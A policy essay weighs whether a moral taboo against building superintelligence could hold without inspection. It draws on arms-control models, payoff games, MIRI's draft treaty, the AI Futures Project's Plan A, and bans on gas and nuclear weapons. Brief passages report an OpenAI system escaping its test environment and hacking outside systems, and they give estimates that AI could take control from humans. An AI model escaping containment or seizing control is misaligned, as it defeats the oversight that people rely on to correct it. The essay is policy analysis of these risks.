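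A commenter called Drake, who works on making Anthropic's models more capable, believes that this work reduces the risk of extinction overall, but sees about a 25% chance that it is a horrible mistake. Miller called this special pleading. He said that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year while superintelligence could kill 8 billion, and that AI workers feel morally superior mainly because society has had longer to stigmatize tobacco. Miller may be right about that, but Drake has heard the case against the work and still has a moral reason to do it. A scientist in a secret defence laboratory would also have a moral reason, which is that the enemy will build the technology if their own side doesn't.

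Other commenters accepted the condemnation but wanted to change its target. TsviBT would call the work evil, but not everyone who does it, because calling people evil keeps them from changing their minds gradually. Miller answered that a decade of friendly conversation with developers had failed, and that critics should polarize people before losing what leverage they had. TsviBT's approach looks better for getting insiders to report, though, because an engineer with doubts needs someone outside to confide in and won't choose a person who has called them a traitor to their species.

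Security services are the hardest for stigma to reach. Miller expects agents of the FBI and China's Ministry of State Security to support it, since a new threat brings budgets and status. Those incentives might make them keen to police private companies. But a secret state program would probably belong to the same services or their military counterparts, and its staff would work with colleagues who approved of it.

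Knight pointed out that moral stigma did not stop the people who developed nuclear weapons. Knight said physicists ostracized Edward Teller for helping to end Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance, not for wanting bigger bombs. Miller replied that the peace movement stigmatized the use and spread of nuclear weapons, and that this may have influenced Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer who reportedly refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo in 1962. If so, stigma can influence a serving officer even under extreme pressure. But Arkhipov refused to use a weapon that Soviet engineers had already agreed to build, so his refusal doesn't show that stigma can restrain development.

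## The case that a taboo without inspection would fail

The whole world would have noticed the launch that Arkhipov refused to approve. Sceptics think a taboo on developing superintelligence would be much harder to maintain, because outsiders can't see the work and no single event marks a violation. The winner might also gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it impose its will on rivals before they can respond.

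### What the sceptics say

Miotti wants states to use satellites to watch for very large data centres. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches about the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, replies in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that such a building might just as well be used to mine bitcoin, stream films or process Alibaba's orders. A photograph alone doesn't show what the computers are doing, though other clues, such as chip purchases, could narrow the possibilities.

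He also says that no test separates a superintelligent system from today's systems, or research that leads towards superintelligence from other advanced research. An effective ban would therefore have to stop all advanced research and take current frontier models off the market. Tannenwald describes the nuclear taboo as having a bright line between use and non-use. A legislature can set a line for AI in law, as the Sanders bill does for its pause at 10^25 arithmetic operations, but it is hard to imagine people feeling ashamed of exceeding that number.

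The objection about advantage comes from people who take superintelligence more seriously. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes, and then disputes, the argument that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, so each will carry on even though both would be better off stopping. The paper cites the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which pointed to a roadmap to superintelligence from Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. The institute concluded that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

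These critics have different theories. Jerry Kaplan doubts that runaway superintelligence is coming, so he sees nothing for a cheater to gain.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Inspectors could settle some of these doubts, but the history of arms control gives little reason to expect that states would let them in. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats states' willingness to admit inspectors as a key issue for any international restriction on superintelligence.

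In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why states so seldom let their rivals inspect them. The world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016, although rivals could in principle negotiate the same settlements without paying for the weapons. People usually explain this by the fear that rivals would cheat on an agreement, but a state could remove that fear by allowing inspections.

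They answer that inspection gives a rival too much military information. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learn things that would help their own side attack it. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much about the other side's military that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If no level of access meets both requirements, the states go on arming.

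A state that turns inspectors away may be complying, but its rival may still conclude that it is cheating. This happened with Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what they revealed to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence that the programmes continued, but they presumed so because Iraq had hidden such work before. The United States invaded in 2003.

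Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict between transparency and security in interwar and Cold War negotiations. Together with the Iraqi case, the arms races they examine account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

### Agreements that rely on spies and satellites

Coe and Vaynman also consider "closed deals", in which each side relies only on its own intelligence. A taboo without inspection is much like a closed deal. Such deals can work. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit construction of their largest warships because spies could check the numbers, but they failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces.

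In the model, one state might arm in secret and the other watches it. (Similar results hold when both can arm.) Leaving out a discount for delay, a closed deal is possible when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an unsuccessful round. S is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, which it withdraws if it discovers cheating. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than if it were caught without the weapon and punished, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

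Suppose, for illustration, that S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. If each round of secret work has a 10% chance of success, a rival that would detect about 11% of failed rounds can deter the work. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the rival must detect about 38%. Deterrence therefore requires much better spying as research gets faster, which is a problem for a taboo on AI because AI speeds up research.

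A complete ban, which is what the campaigners want for superintelligence, is also harder to monitor than a limit. Coe and Vaynman observe that holding a technically proficient state to zero nuclear weapons would take more monitoring than holding it to a hundred, because cheating on a ban would change the balance of power more.

Coe and Vaynman's model doesn't include shame, but shame is easy to add. Shame felt while doing the work would raise k, and disgrace after discovery would add to the punishment, so either would make a closed deal easier to keep. In the model, if inspection carried no military risk, the two states could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat, because good enough monitoring would let the other state respond as soon as cheating began. The model therefore gives sceptics less support on this point than they might expect, and it implies that a large prize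 is most dangerous to a prohibition without inspectors.

### Why AI is a hard case

Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspectors than equally powerful cyber weapons, because a warship is large and looks nothing like a civilian product. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply related work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to AI. Vaynman and Volpe consider how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses of a technology, and how far the technology has spread through a country's economy and armed forces. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widespread. General-purpose AI has both problems, and Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to succeed.

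Military use of AI is spreading. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe an American programme to connect information and commanders across the armed forces, with AI helping to analyse incoming data and speed up decisions. The Pentagon plans to include nuclear command and communications in the programme. Defence contractors have also partnered with leading AI companies to build military tools on frontier models. Foreign inspectors who examined such a model closely enough to judge its abilities might learn how the army that uses it would fight.

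A narrower test could ease this problem. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Experts built a device that distinguished the two missiles by the neutrons their warheads gave off, so inspectors could check for the banned missile with little disruption. Fujimoto and Benz say AI has no equivalent physical measurement. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

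Fujimoto and Benz also list three differences between AI and nuclear weapons that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison pointed out in 2023. Private companies lead AI development, AI is digital, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Coe and Vaynman expect civilian sites to hold fewer military secrets than government ones, so private ownership could make inspection easier, though this benefit shrinks as the companies take on defence work.

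Katzke and Futerman make an exception for superintelligence. They expect a project to build it to look different from most civilian AI work, and they note that no economy depends on it, since it does not exist yet. States could also keep the computers that train it away from those that run military AI. But developers are trying to reach superintelligence by improving the general models they already sell to businesses and armies. Such a project would be much harder to separate from ordinary work than one that started from scratch in its own building.

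### A game with stigma in it

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows what stigma would have to achieve. Two states each choose either to restrain themselves or to race to build superintelligence. Stigma lowers a racer's payoff by c, but only if its racing is exposed, which happens with probability d, so the expected loss is c × d. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

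| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 − cd | 1 − cd |

Without stigma, racing is worth 4 instead of 3 if the rival restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The gain is 1 in both cases, so racing is the better choice unless c × d is at least 1.

In this model, a state that fully trusts its rival has as much incentive to race as one that expects betrayal. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 1 + 3p − cd, so racing is worth 1 − cd more whatever p is.

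If the chance of exposure is one in five, d is 0.2 and c must be at least 5, while racing alone is worth only 4. The disgrace would therefore have to hurt a government more than winning would benefit it, and Guzman expects reputation to matter least in this kind of security contest. Katzke and Futerman favour cooperation, but they call a public pledge backed by social consequences a relatively weak commitment. They say no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs enough when a state's survival is at stake.

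A smaller c is enough to deter racing if leaders and engineers feel some of the stigma even when nobody finds out. Suppose a quarter of c is private shame, which a racer always feels, and the rest depends on exposure. With d at 0.2, the expected penalty is 0.25c + 0.15c, or 0.4c, which deters racing once c reaches 2.5, half the earlier figure. Even if secrecy were perfect, a c of 4 would be enough. If all of the stigma were private, detection would not matter and a c of 1 would be enough.

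A taboo without inspectors therefore has its best chance of working through private shame, but people feel that shame only if they recognise that they are violating the taboo. An engineer who improves a model's ability to write software can sincerely believe that this is ordinary product work, especially if no agreed test shows otherwise.

### How the objections reinforce one another

The game so far has favored the taboo by assuming that a state that restrains itself alone ends up only 1 point worse off than in a mutual race. The loss would be far greater if the winner could dictate terms to everyone else. Suppose restraint alone is worth −5 instead of 0. Racing still gains a state only 1 point against a rival that holds back, but it gains 6 points against one that races.

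Doubt about the rival now matters. A state that is 90% sure its rival is holding back gains 1.5 on average by racing, before counting stigma. If all the stigma depends on exposure and d is still 0.2, c must rise from 5 to 7.5 to offset that gain. If the state is only 50% sure, c must be 17.5. Inspectors could both reduce the doubt and raise d, but satellites might do little of either if their images can't distinguish a secret project from a film-streaming service.

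An unclear line between banned and permitted training weakens the taboo further, because a government that is caught can say it was training an ordinary model. If that excuse halves the stigma, even the government that was 90% sure its rival would hold back will race unless the full stigma for an undisputed violation is at least 15. Poor visibility, an ambiguous offence and a large prize therefore multiply one another's effects.

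Some of the strongest supporters of a ban agree that it needs more than disapproval. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that some governments might be reckless enough to go ahead anyway. It says, "Monitoring is necessary. Enforcement is necessary."

### Whether racing pays at all

Katzke and Futerman dispute an assumption behind the argument so far, that a state gains by racing while its rival holds back. They argue that a race could provoke a war, that the winner might lose control of its own system, and that whoever controlled it could overthrow democracy at home. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. A state with those payoffs should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even poor verification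 might be enough.

That low threshold depends on a mild penalty for being the only state that holds back. Elsewhere, Katzke and Futerman count falling under a rival's complete control as a worst-case outcome. If holding back alone led to that outcome, and it were worth −20 with their other numbers unchanged, a state would need to be about 72% sure that its rival would hold back too.

Roussel and colleagues reach a more conditional answer. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the outcome depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, how much the winner gains, how far ahead the leading state is and how sure states are that superintelligence is possible. If both states think losing control would be bad enough, they pause out of self-interest. If they fear it less and are nearly level, both race. In some cases in between, both prefer a mutual pause but need to trust each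 other. In others, the leading state pauses while the other races to overtake it, so a taboo that took hold only in the leading state would not stop the race.

Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, though they think it is growing as fear of losing control spreads. A taboo could help by making leaders take that danger more seriously.

### Objections to any ban

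Some critics would reject a prohibition even if every state admitted inspectors. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that nuclear controls work because a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which few countries can get without help, and suppliers can together refuse to sell. AI has no such input, because trained models are software that people can copy indefinitely, and better algorithms can make up for weaker chips.

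The essay also argues that AI's strategic value grows by degrees, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. This makes a violation harder to define, but it weakens the objection about decisive advantage, because a state that fell slightly behind could catch up. The essay allows that superintelligence might be an exception and give its creator a lasting lead, but calls the concept ambiguous and unproven.

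Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta who now chairs AMI Labs, thinks people are trying to make advanced AI safe before they know what it is. In 2023, TechSpot reported that he compared this to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. By the same reasoning, a ban on jet engines in the 1920s would have prevented the work that later made them reliable.

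LeCun still held this view in October 2026, when he told an audience in Seoul that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He expects AI to advance gradually across many fields, so he rules out the sudden arrival of a system that could dominate humanity. His comparison with jets depends on this gradual progress. Engineers can learn from a crash because the rest of the world survives it, but supporters of a ban fear that nobody would get a second attempt with superintelligence. Still, it will be difficult to make scientists ashamed of the work if respected colleagues regard it as ordinary engineering.

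Supporters of a ban answer the uranium argument by saying that advanced chips are scarce too. Taiwanese and Dutch companies dominate their manufacture, and Miotti points out that the leading designs come overwhelmingly from one American firm, Nvidia. AI Frontiers accepts that chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium, but it cites large-scale chip smuggling into China and predicts that Chinese companies will learn to make their own.

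While chips remain scarce, suppliers could deny them to a country that has few, without sending inspectors there. But the two rivals in the original example already have enough chips for a secret project, so either could go ahead without new supplies, much as states that already had nuclear weapons could keep them when uranium controls made it harder for others to build their own.

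## The case for building the norm and inspection together

Two rivals that already own enough chips for a secret project can reassure each other only by showing how they use those chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty for this purpose. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has written a competing plan. Both groups assume that the United States and China distrust each other too much to rely on a promise.

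### A ban that inspectors could check

The institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban anyone from developing AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until they can do it safely, which might take decades. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so the draft implements the ban as limits on things inspectors can count.

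Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill. Some existing models exceed the 10^24 limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using such models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

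Members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor what they do. At first inspectors would have continuous physical access, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some visits. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10^15 useful operations a second, which is fast for an H100, together they would perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10^24.

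Better algorithms would erode these limits. The draft cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in just over four years and 10^22 in about eight and a half. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only permitted methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done banned research.

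The United States and China would lead the coalition. The drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only those two countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The two countries would attract other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and would press holdouts with export controls and sanctions. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could act to disrupt the project.

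The drafters consider verification essential because each leading power would assume that the other was hiding chips. Voluntary chip registration wouldn't be enough, since some owners would refuse. Software that reports remotely on what a chip is doing wouldn't be enough either, because an owner could hide the chip and never install the update. If leaders suspected a covert project, they might abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

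The drafters acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty. Their staged version would start with confidence-building and transparency measures, then add more demanding obligations as political will grew. A norm would matter most in the early stages, when each government would have to rely more on trusting the other.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its year-by-year scenario, the two powers agree in 2029 to what Axios' *First look* reports as a "verified slowdown", which there delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

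*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a first year that relies on crude checks. Large data-centre owners and their suppliers declare their major purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing capacity. Meanwhile, all new training stops, but existing models keep running. Each side fits devices in the other's data centres to confirm that nobody is training new models. Training resumes in 2030 under an agreement that makes almost all AI research public. In 2035, once AI matches the best human experts in every field, progress pauses again to give researchers time to work on alignment.

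Plan A forbids a secret race and postpones superintelligence without condemning it for ever. Under this plan, the shameful act would be training a model in secret, which is easier to recognise than a research step that comes too close to superintelligence. But people who think creating superintelligence is immoral in itself would find the rule too weak.

Plan A's authors don't expect it to happen. Hamamoto reports that five of them put the chance at 3–15%, while Rodriguez and Cox (2026) give a range of 5–20% for Plan A or something like it. All five consider a nearly unrestrained race the most likely path, at 25–50%. Even if governments adopted Plan A, the authors estimate a 19–30% chance that AI systems would take control from humans.

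### Making inspectors acceptable

In one of the AI Futures Project's alternative stories, the will is missing. China insists on verifying a deal for itself, the United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres, and the negotiations fail. In Coe and Vaynman's account of arms control, states refuse inspection like this because inspectors might learn military secrets. A norm against superintelligence would not reduce that risk, but leaders who felt strongly that nobody should build it might accept more risk to prevent it, and voters might punish a government that turned inspectors away.

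The institute expects the will to come from fear, once leaders understand that they face even a 10% chance of human extinction. Kokotajlo, who stresses domestic law, told Lawfare, a website on law and national security, in August 2026 that China would be more likely to agree if the United States had already begun to apply a good version of the deal at home. Rodriguez and Cox note that American restraint would also slow China, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress.

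In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Kokotajlo called the petition very encouraging and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. According to Lawfare's interviewer, Kokotajlo also raised his odds of Plan A from 15% to 18% after an OpenAI system escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems. Both events suggest growing worry more than stigma, since someone can sign the petition and keep training models.

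### Covering what inspectors see poorly

The institute's draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to police research, because research is much harder to see than hardware. All three would work better if, as Miller expects, stigma made researchers more willing to report one another.

In Plan S, the AI Futures Project's story of an indefinite shutdown, AI research becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists. Covert projects appear in many places, but talented researchers become scarce and progress is at least ten times slower. If algorithmic progress slowed by that factor, the fall from 10^26 to 10^24 operations would take about 42 years instead of four. Because Plan S is fiction, it shows only what the AI Futures Project finds plausible. It also gives little support to the hope of beginning with stigma, since the research taboo in the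 story accompanies a verified deal that covers 99% of the world's AI computing capacity by the end of 2030.

Plan A treats research differently from the institute's draft and would need a different professional norm. A scientist who found a better training method in an approved laboratory would have to publish it, whereas under the draft even looking for the method could be a crime.

One critic in the online discussion of Plan A argued that open publication would probably lead someone to an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted penalties for sharing such ideas. One of the plan's authors replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but was open to stricter rules if governments had the will and could reduce the harm.

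Another participant asked what would happen if both governments learned of such an algorithm. Each could then run superintelligence secretly, so the deal would last only if both were convinced enough of the danger to refrain anyway. The participant thought this was possible, but much harder than getting them to accept an inspected deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, also warns that deals between distrustful states will become impossible once dangerous AI needs only academic-grade hardware. Restraint would then depend on belief in the danger again, with far more at stake than in the early stages. Inspection can give a taboo time to form, but it may not be able to replace one permanently.

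### If prohibition waits for inspection

If a ban cannot begin until inspectors are ready, opponents can easily block it by continuing to object to the inspectors. Kokotajlo sees a version of this problem in Plan A and regrets that almost nothing important happens in the story until China agrees. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has suggested that the United States might regulate its own companies first and then seek international coordination. One of its options is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally.

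The institute has two reasons of its own for moving quickly. Large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet, but governments may build them as they realize what superintelligence could do. And once somebody has trained a dangerous model, a treaty would also have to control who runs it, which would require more invasive checks than a limit on training.

Both plans can begin with imperfect tools. Plan A stops training while engineers develop better monitoring, and the draft treaty relies on human inspectors until the on-chip devices are ready. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, finds that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That effort would need money and political support before there is any agreement to verify.

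Others think Plan A concedes too much. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who doubts the plan would work as written but thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down. The plan's authors are sympathetic to a shutdown and say it might even be better, but they still prefer Plan A. They think even a well-run shutdown could collapse within a decade or so, restarting the race with less alignment research done.

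### If the checks are themselves dangerous

A government that can track chips, monitor training and question researchers can abuse those powers. The institute's drafters admit this and propose narrow legal authority, shared control among states and transparency as safeguards. They argue the present course is more dangerous, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history.

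That reply depends on someone being able to control superintelligence, which the drafters think unlikely with current methods. It also does little to persuade people who don't expect superintelligence soon, since they would see the surveillance as a burden with no benefit. thezvi, who wants governments to consider Plan A seriously, agrees that such people should oppose it.

The drafters have a better answer on research. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, ordinary consumer computers will eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. The drafters doubt anyone could monitor those machines and say it would be morally undesirable to try. They hope that restricting a small group of specialists now will avoid the need to monitor everyone. A strong professional taboo would help, since the more researchers hold back by choice, the less a state needs to spy on them.

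Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a different danger. Plan A holds back software while the world's computing capacity grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, the race would resume with far more hardware. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes research about three times faster, so a ten-thousandfold increase would make it roughly 80 times faster.

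The proposed solution is to make the new data centres easy to destroy. Each power would hold kill switches for the other's new sites. As a cruder safeguard, China would build its sites in Canada and the United States would build its sites in Mongolia. The rival could easily seize the buildings there, and the owner would destroy the chips before that happened. Kokotajlo hopes this would be less likely to start a war than missile strikes on data centres.

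The institute's treaty avoids that build-up but leaves existing chips in place. If a state broke out, the others might therefore have only a short response window, the time between learning of its secret advance and it being too late to act. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could extend the window to a decade or more, but people would lose AI services they already use. The drafters chose to keep the chips and rely on strong verification and a willingness to enforce.

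In Plan A, political breakdown is a bigger risk than undetected cheating. A passage from the scenario, quoted in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, gives a covert project about a 10% chance of reaching top-expert level undetected before 2040, and the deal about a 50% chance of dissolving or seriously weakening by then. If inspections ended, any norm that had formed under the agreement would have to restrain both states without them.

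## What past weapons restraint depended on

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but inspectors began visiting stockpiles and factories only in 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. Miller cites gas as a case in which moral revulsion made a ban easier to pass. If revulsion also led armies to obey the ban, the two rivals in the original example have some reason to hope that a taboo could work without inspection, but if armies obeyed because of some other condition, that condition would have to hold for the rivals too.

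### Gas from Ypres to Syria

An earlier ban, in which European states renounced projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas at The Hague in 1899, collapsed during the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) recount in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that on 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the breeze carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French lines, where it killed or injured about 6,000 men. When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that the ban covered only projectiles. The British released chlorine a few months later, and by the end of the war the armies had fired 66 million gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead.

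Under the 1925 Protocol, states could still make and store gas. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it, so in effect they promised only not to use gas first.

All the major powers had gas when the Second World War broke out. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each stockpiled tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. They bombed one another's cities and still kept gas off the battlefield, apart from a few incidents in Poland that may have been accidents. (Germany did murder people with gas in the Holocaust.)

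The ban failed elsewhere. Italian aircraft sprayed mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, though Italy and Ethiopia had both joined the Protocol. Japan used gas in China, which had no gas of its own. Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, and against Kurdish civilians at Halabja in 1988. Scharre and Lamberth report that Iran used chemical weapons too. Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria gassed its own people both before and after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013.

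Italy and Iraq faced few penalties for using chemical weapons. The League of Nations imposed limited sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia and lifted them in 1936, after Italy had won.

### Why armies held back

Some scholars credit the taboo itself with restraining the use of gas. The political scientist Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, traces the moral arguments against gas from the Hague conferences to the 1993 convention. People despised poison long before chlorine shells existed. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons*, finds customs or laws against poison among the ancient Greeks, Indians and Romans, and suggests that it feels like a betrayal because it takes its victims unaware. Gas inherited poison's reputation, and years of non-use added to it. The presenters of BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, who interviewed Price, describe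 the taboo as a dotted line that had become a solid red one by the end of the century.

In studies published in the 1990s, Jeffrey Legro, another political scientist, compared gas warfare with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians, which governments had also tried to limit before 1939. The rules on submarines were among the clearest, but they soon broke down. Legro argued that each service's culture, meaning its settled idea of how to fight, mattered more than the strength of the rule. British airmen had built their force around bombing and wanted to bomb. Army officers in Britain and Germany saw gas as a nuisance that did not fit their plans, so they had little wish to use it.

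Scharre and Lamberth put more weight on fear of retaliation in kind. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded, and the United States considered it for an invasion of Japan, but each side expected the other to answer with gas. They also stress that gas had little military value. In 1915 nobody knew how well gas would work, and generals were desperate to break the stalemate. By 1939 generals knew that a prepared army could put on masks and keep fighting, so a government that used gas would suffer retaliation and gain little.

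Ethiopia, China and Syria's civilians had no gas to retaliate with, which fits the explanation that fear of retaliation restrained its use. Their cases fit the explanation that gas had low military value almost as well, because people without gas usually had no masks either, and gas is more effective against unprotected people. *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015) treats gas as an exception to the rule that effective weapons escape bans, since it has proved useful in many situations. Those situations mostly involved unprotected people, who were also the least able to retaliate, so few historical cases could separate the two explanations.

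The bombing of cities suggests that fear of retaliation is not enough to sustain restraint. Early in the Second World War, Hitler held back from bombing British cities because Britain might do the same to Germany. Then German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain struck back, and the restraint ended. Governments feared retaliation for both gas and bombing, but air forces expected far more from bombing than armies did from gas. A ban on gas also leaves little to interpret, whereas a rule that lets pilots bomb a factory but not the houses around it is hard to follow even when they try.

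The taboo probably mattered most in wars between a well-armed state and an enemy that could not retaliate in kind. Watts cites a count that found chemical weapons use in only six of the hundreds of conflicts in the twentieth century. The count may miss a few cases, and many belligerents had no gas, but some had gas and a defenceless enemy and still did not use it. In Vietnam, for example, American forces used tear gas but not lethal gas. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that deterrence, as scholars usually understand it, cannot by itself explain why states left chemical and nuclear weapons unused.

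Those who use a taboo weapon may also show shame afterwards. Both sides in Syria denied using gas. Price argues in *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013) that the denials and the outcry strengthened the norm, and observes in *The World's Red Line* (2013) that the 2013 attack moved other countries to act when more than 100,000 casualties had not. A norm can survive violations in this way if people are still there to condemn them. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence fear that one violation would leave no one to do so. Scharre and Lamberth see Syria as proof that a ruler who does not care about condemnation can override even the strongest taboo.

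### From using gas to making it

Fear of retaliation could restrain states because the Geneva Protocol let them keep their stockpiles. Britain could threaten Germany with gas because it had gas of its own. A state that had kept a promise not to develop superintelligence would have no equivalent weapon in reserve. It could threaten to start its own project or to attack its rival's data centres, but only if it learned of the violation in time.

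Governments saw a ban on making gas as a much bigger step than a ban on using it. Watts reports that many of them demanded verification before they would go beyond their 1925 promise not to use it, and that verification became feasible only as Cold War tensions eased. The 1993 convention forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile chemical weapons, and gives inspectors access. By 2022 its members had destroyed 99% of their declared stocks. Lena Trabucco, who studies military law at the University of Copenhagen, attributes the convention's strength to its institutions as well as the taboo. The 1972 ban on developing biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union was building up a secret programme even as it signed.

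Péczeli (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about emerging technologies, AI among them: arms control can manage competition in them but cannot limit their development.

### Nuclear weapons

The history of nuclear weapons gives campaigners more reason to hope that a taboo can form even when a leading power opposes it. In 1956 Arthur Radford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that using nuclear weapons would become accepted everywhere once people could get hold of them. Tannenwald shows that a protest movement, the United Nations and states without the bomb instead made nuclear use disreputable, while Washington defended its right to it. The stalemate between the superpowers began to matter only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had formed.

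Ordinary citizens seem less inhibited than this history implies. In a 2013 experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino, Americans read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a Syrian laboratory. They chose between conventional and nuclear missile strikes to destroy it, with the same number of civilian deaths expected from each. When both strikes had a 90% chance of success, about 19% preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 70%, about 39% did, and when it fell to 45%, just over half did.

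*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino's 2017 follow-up, described to respondents an imagined war that began when Iran attacked an American aircraft carrier. The United States could either march on Tehran and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56% preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% when it would kill two million. When the alternative to the march was a conventional air raid that would kill 100,000, roughly two-thirds preferred the raid, which suggests that aversion to nuclear weapons as such changed the choice of only about one respondent in nine.

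Both experiments concern the use of weapons, not their development. Still, if public aversion to a weapon gives way when the weapon looks useful, even though everyone has seen its victims, public aversion to superintelligence may also give way when officials say it would win a war.

### Bans that came before the harm

Campaigners want to stop superintelligence before it exists, so bans on weapons nobody had yet used are closer to their case. In 1995 states agreed a protocol against lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) calls the protocol by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon. No member has violated it and no state has used such a laser in war, although it created no inspectorate.

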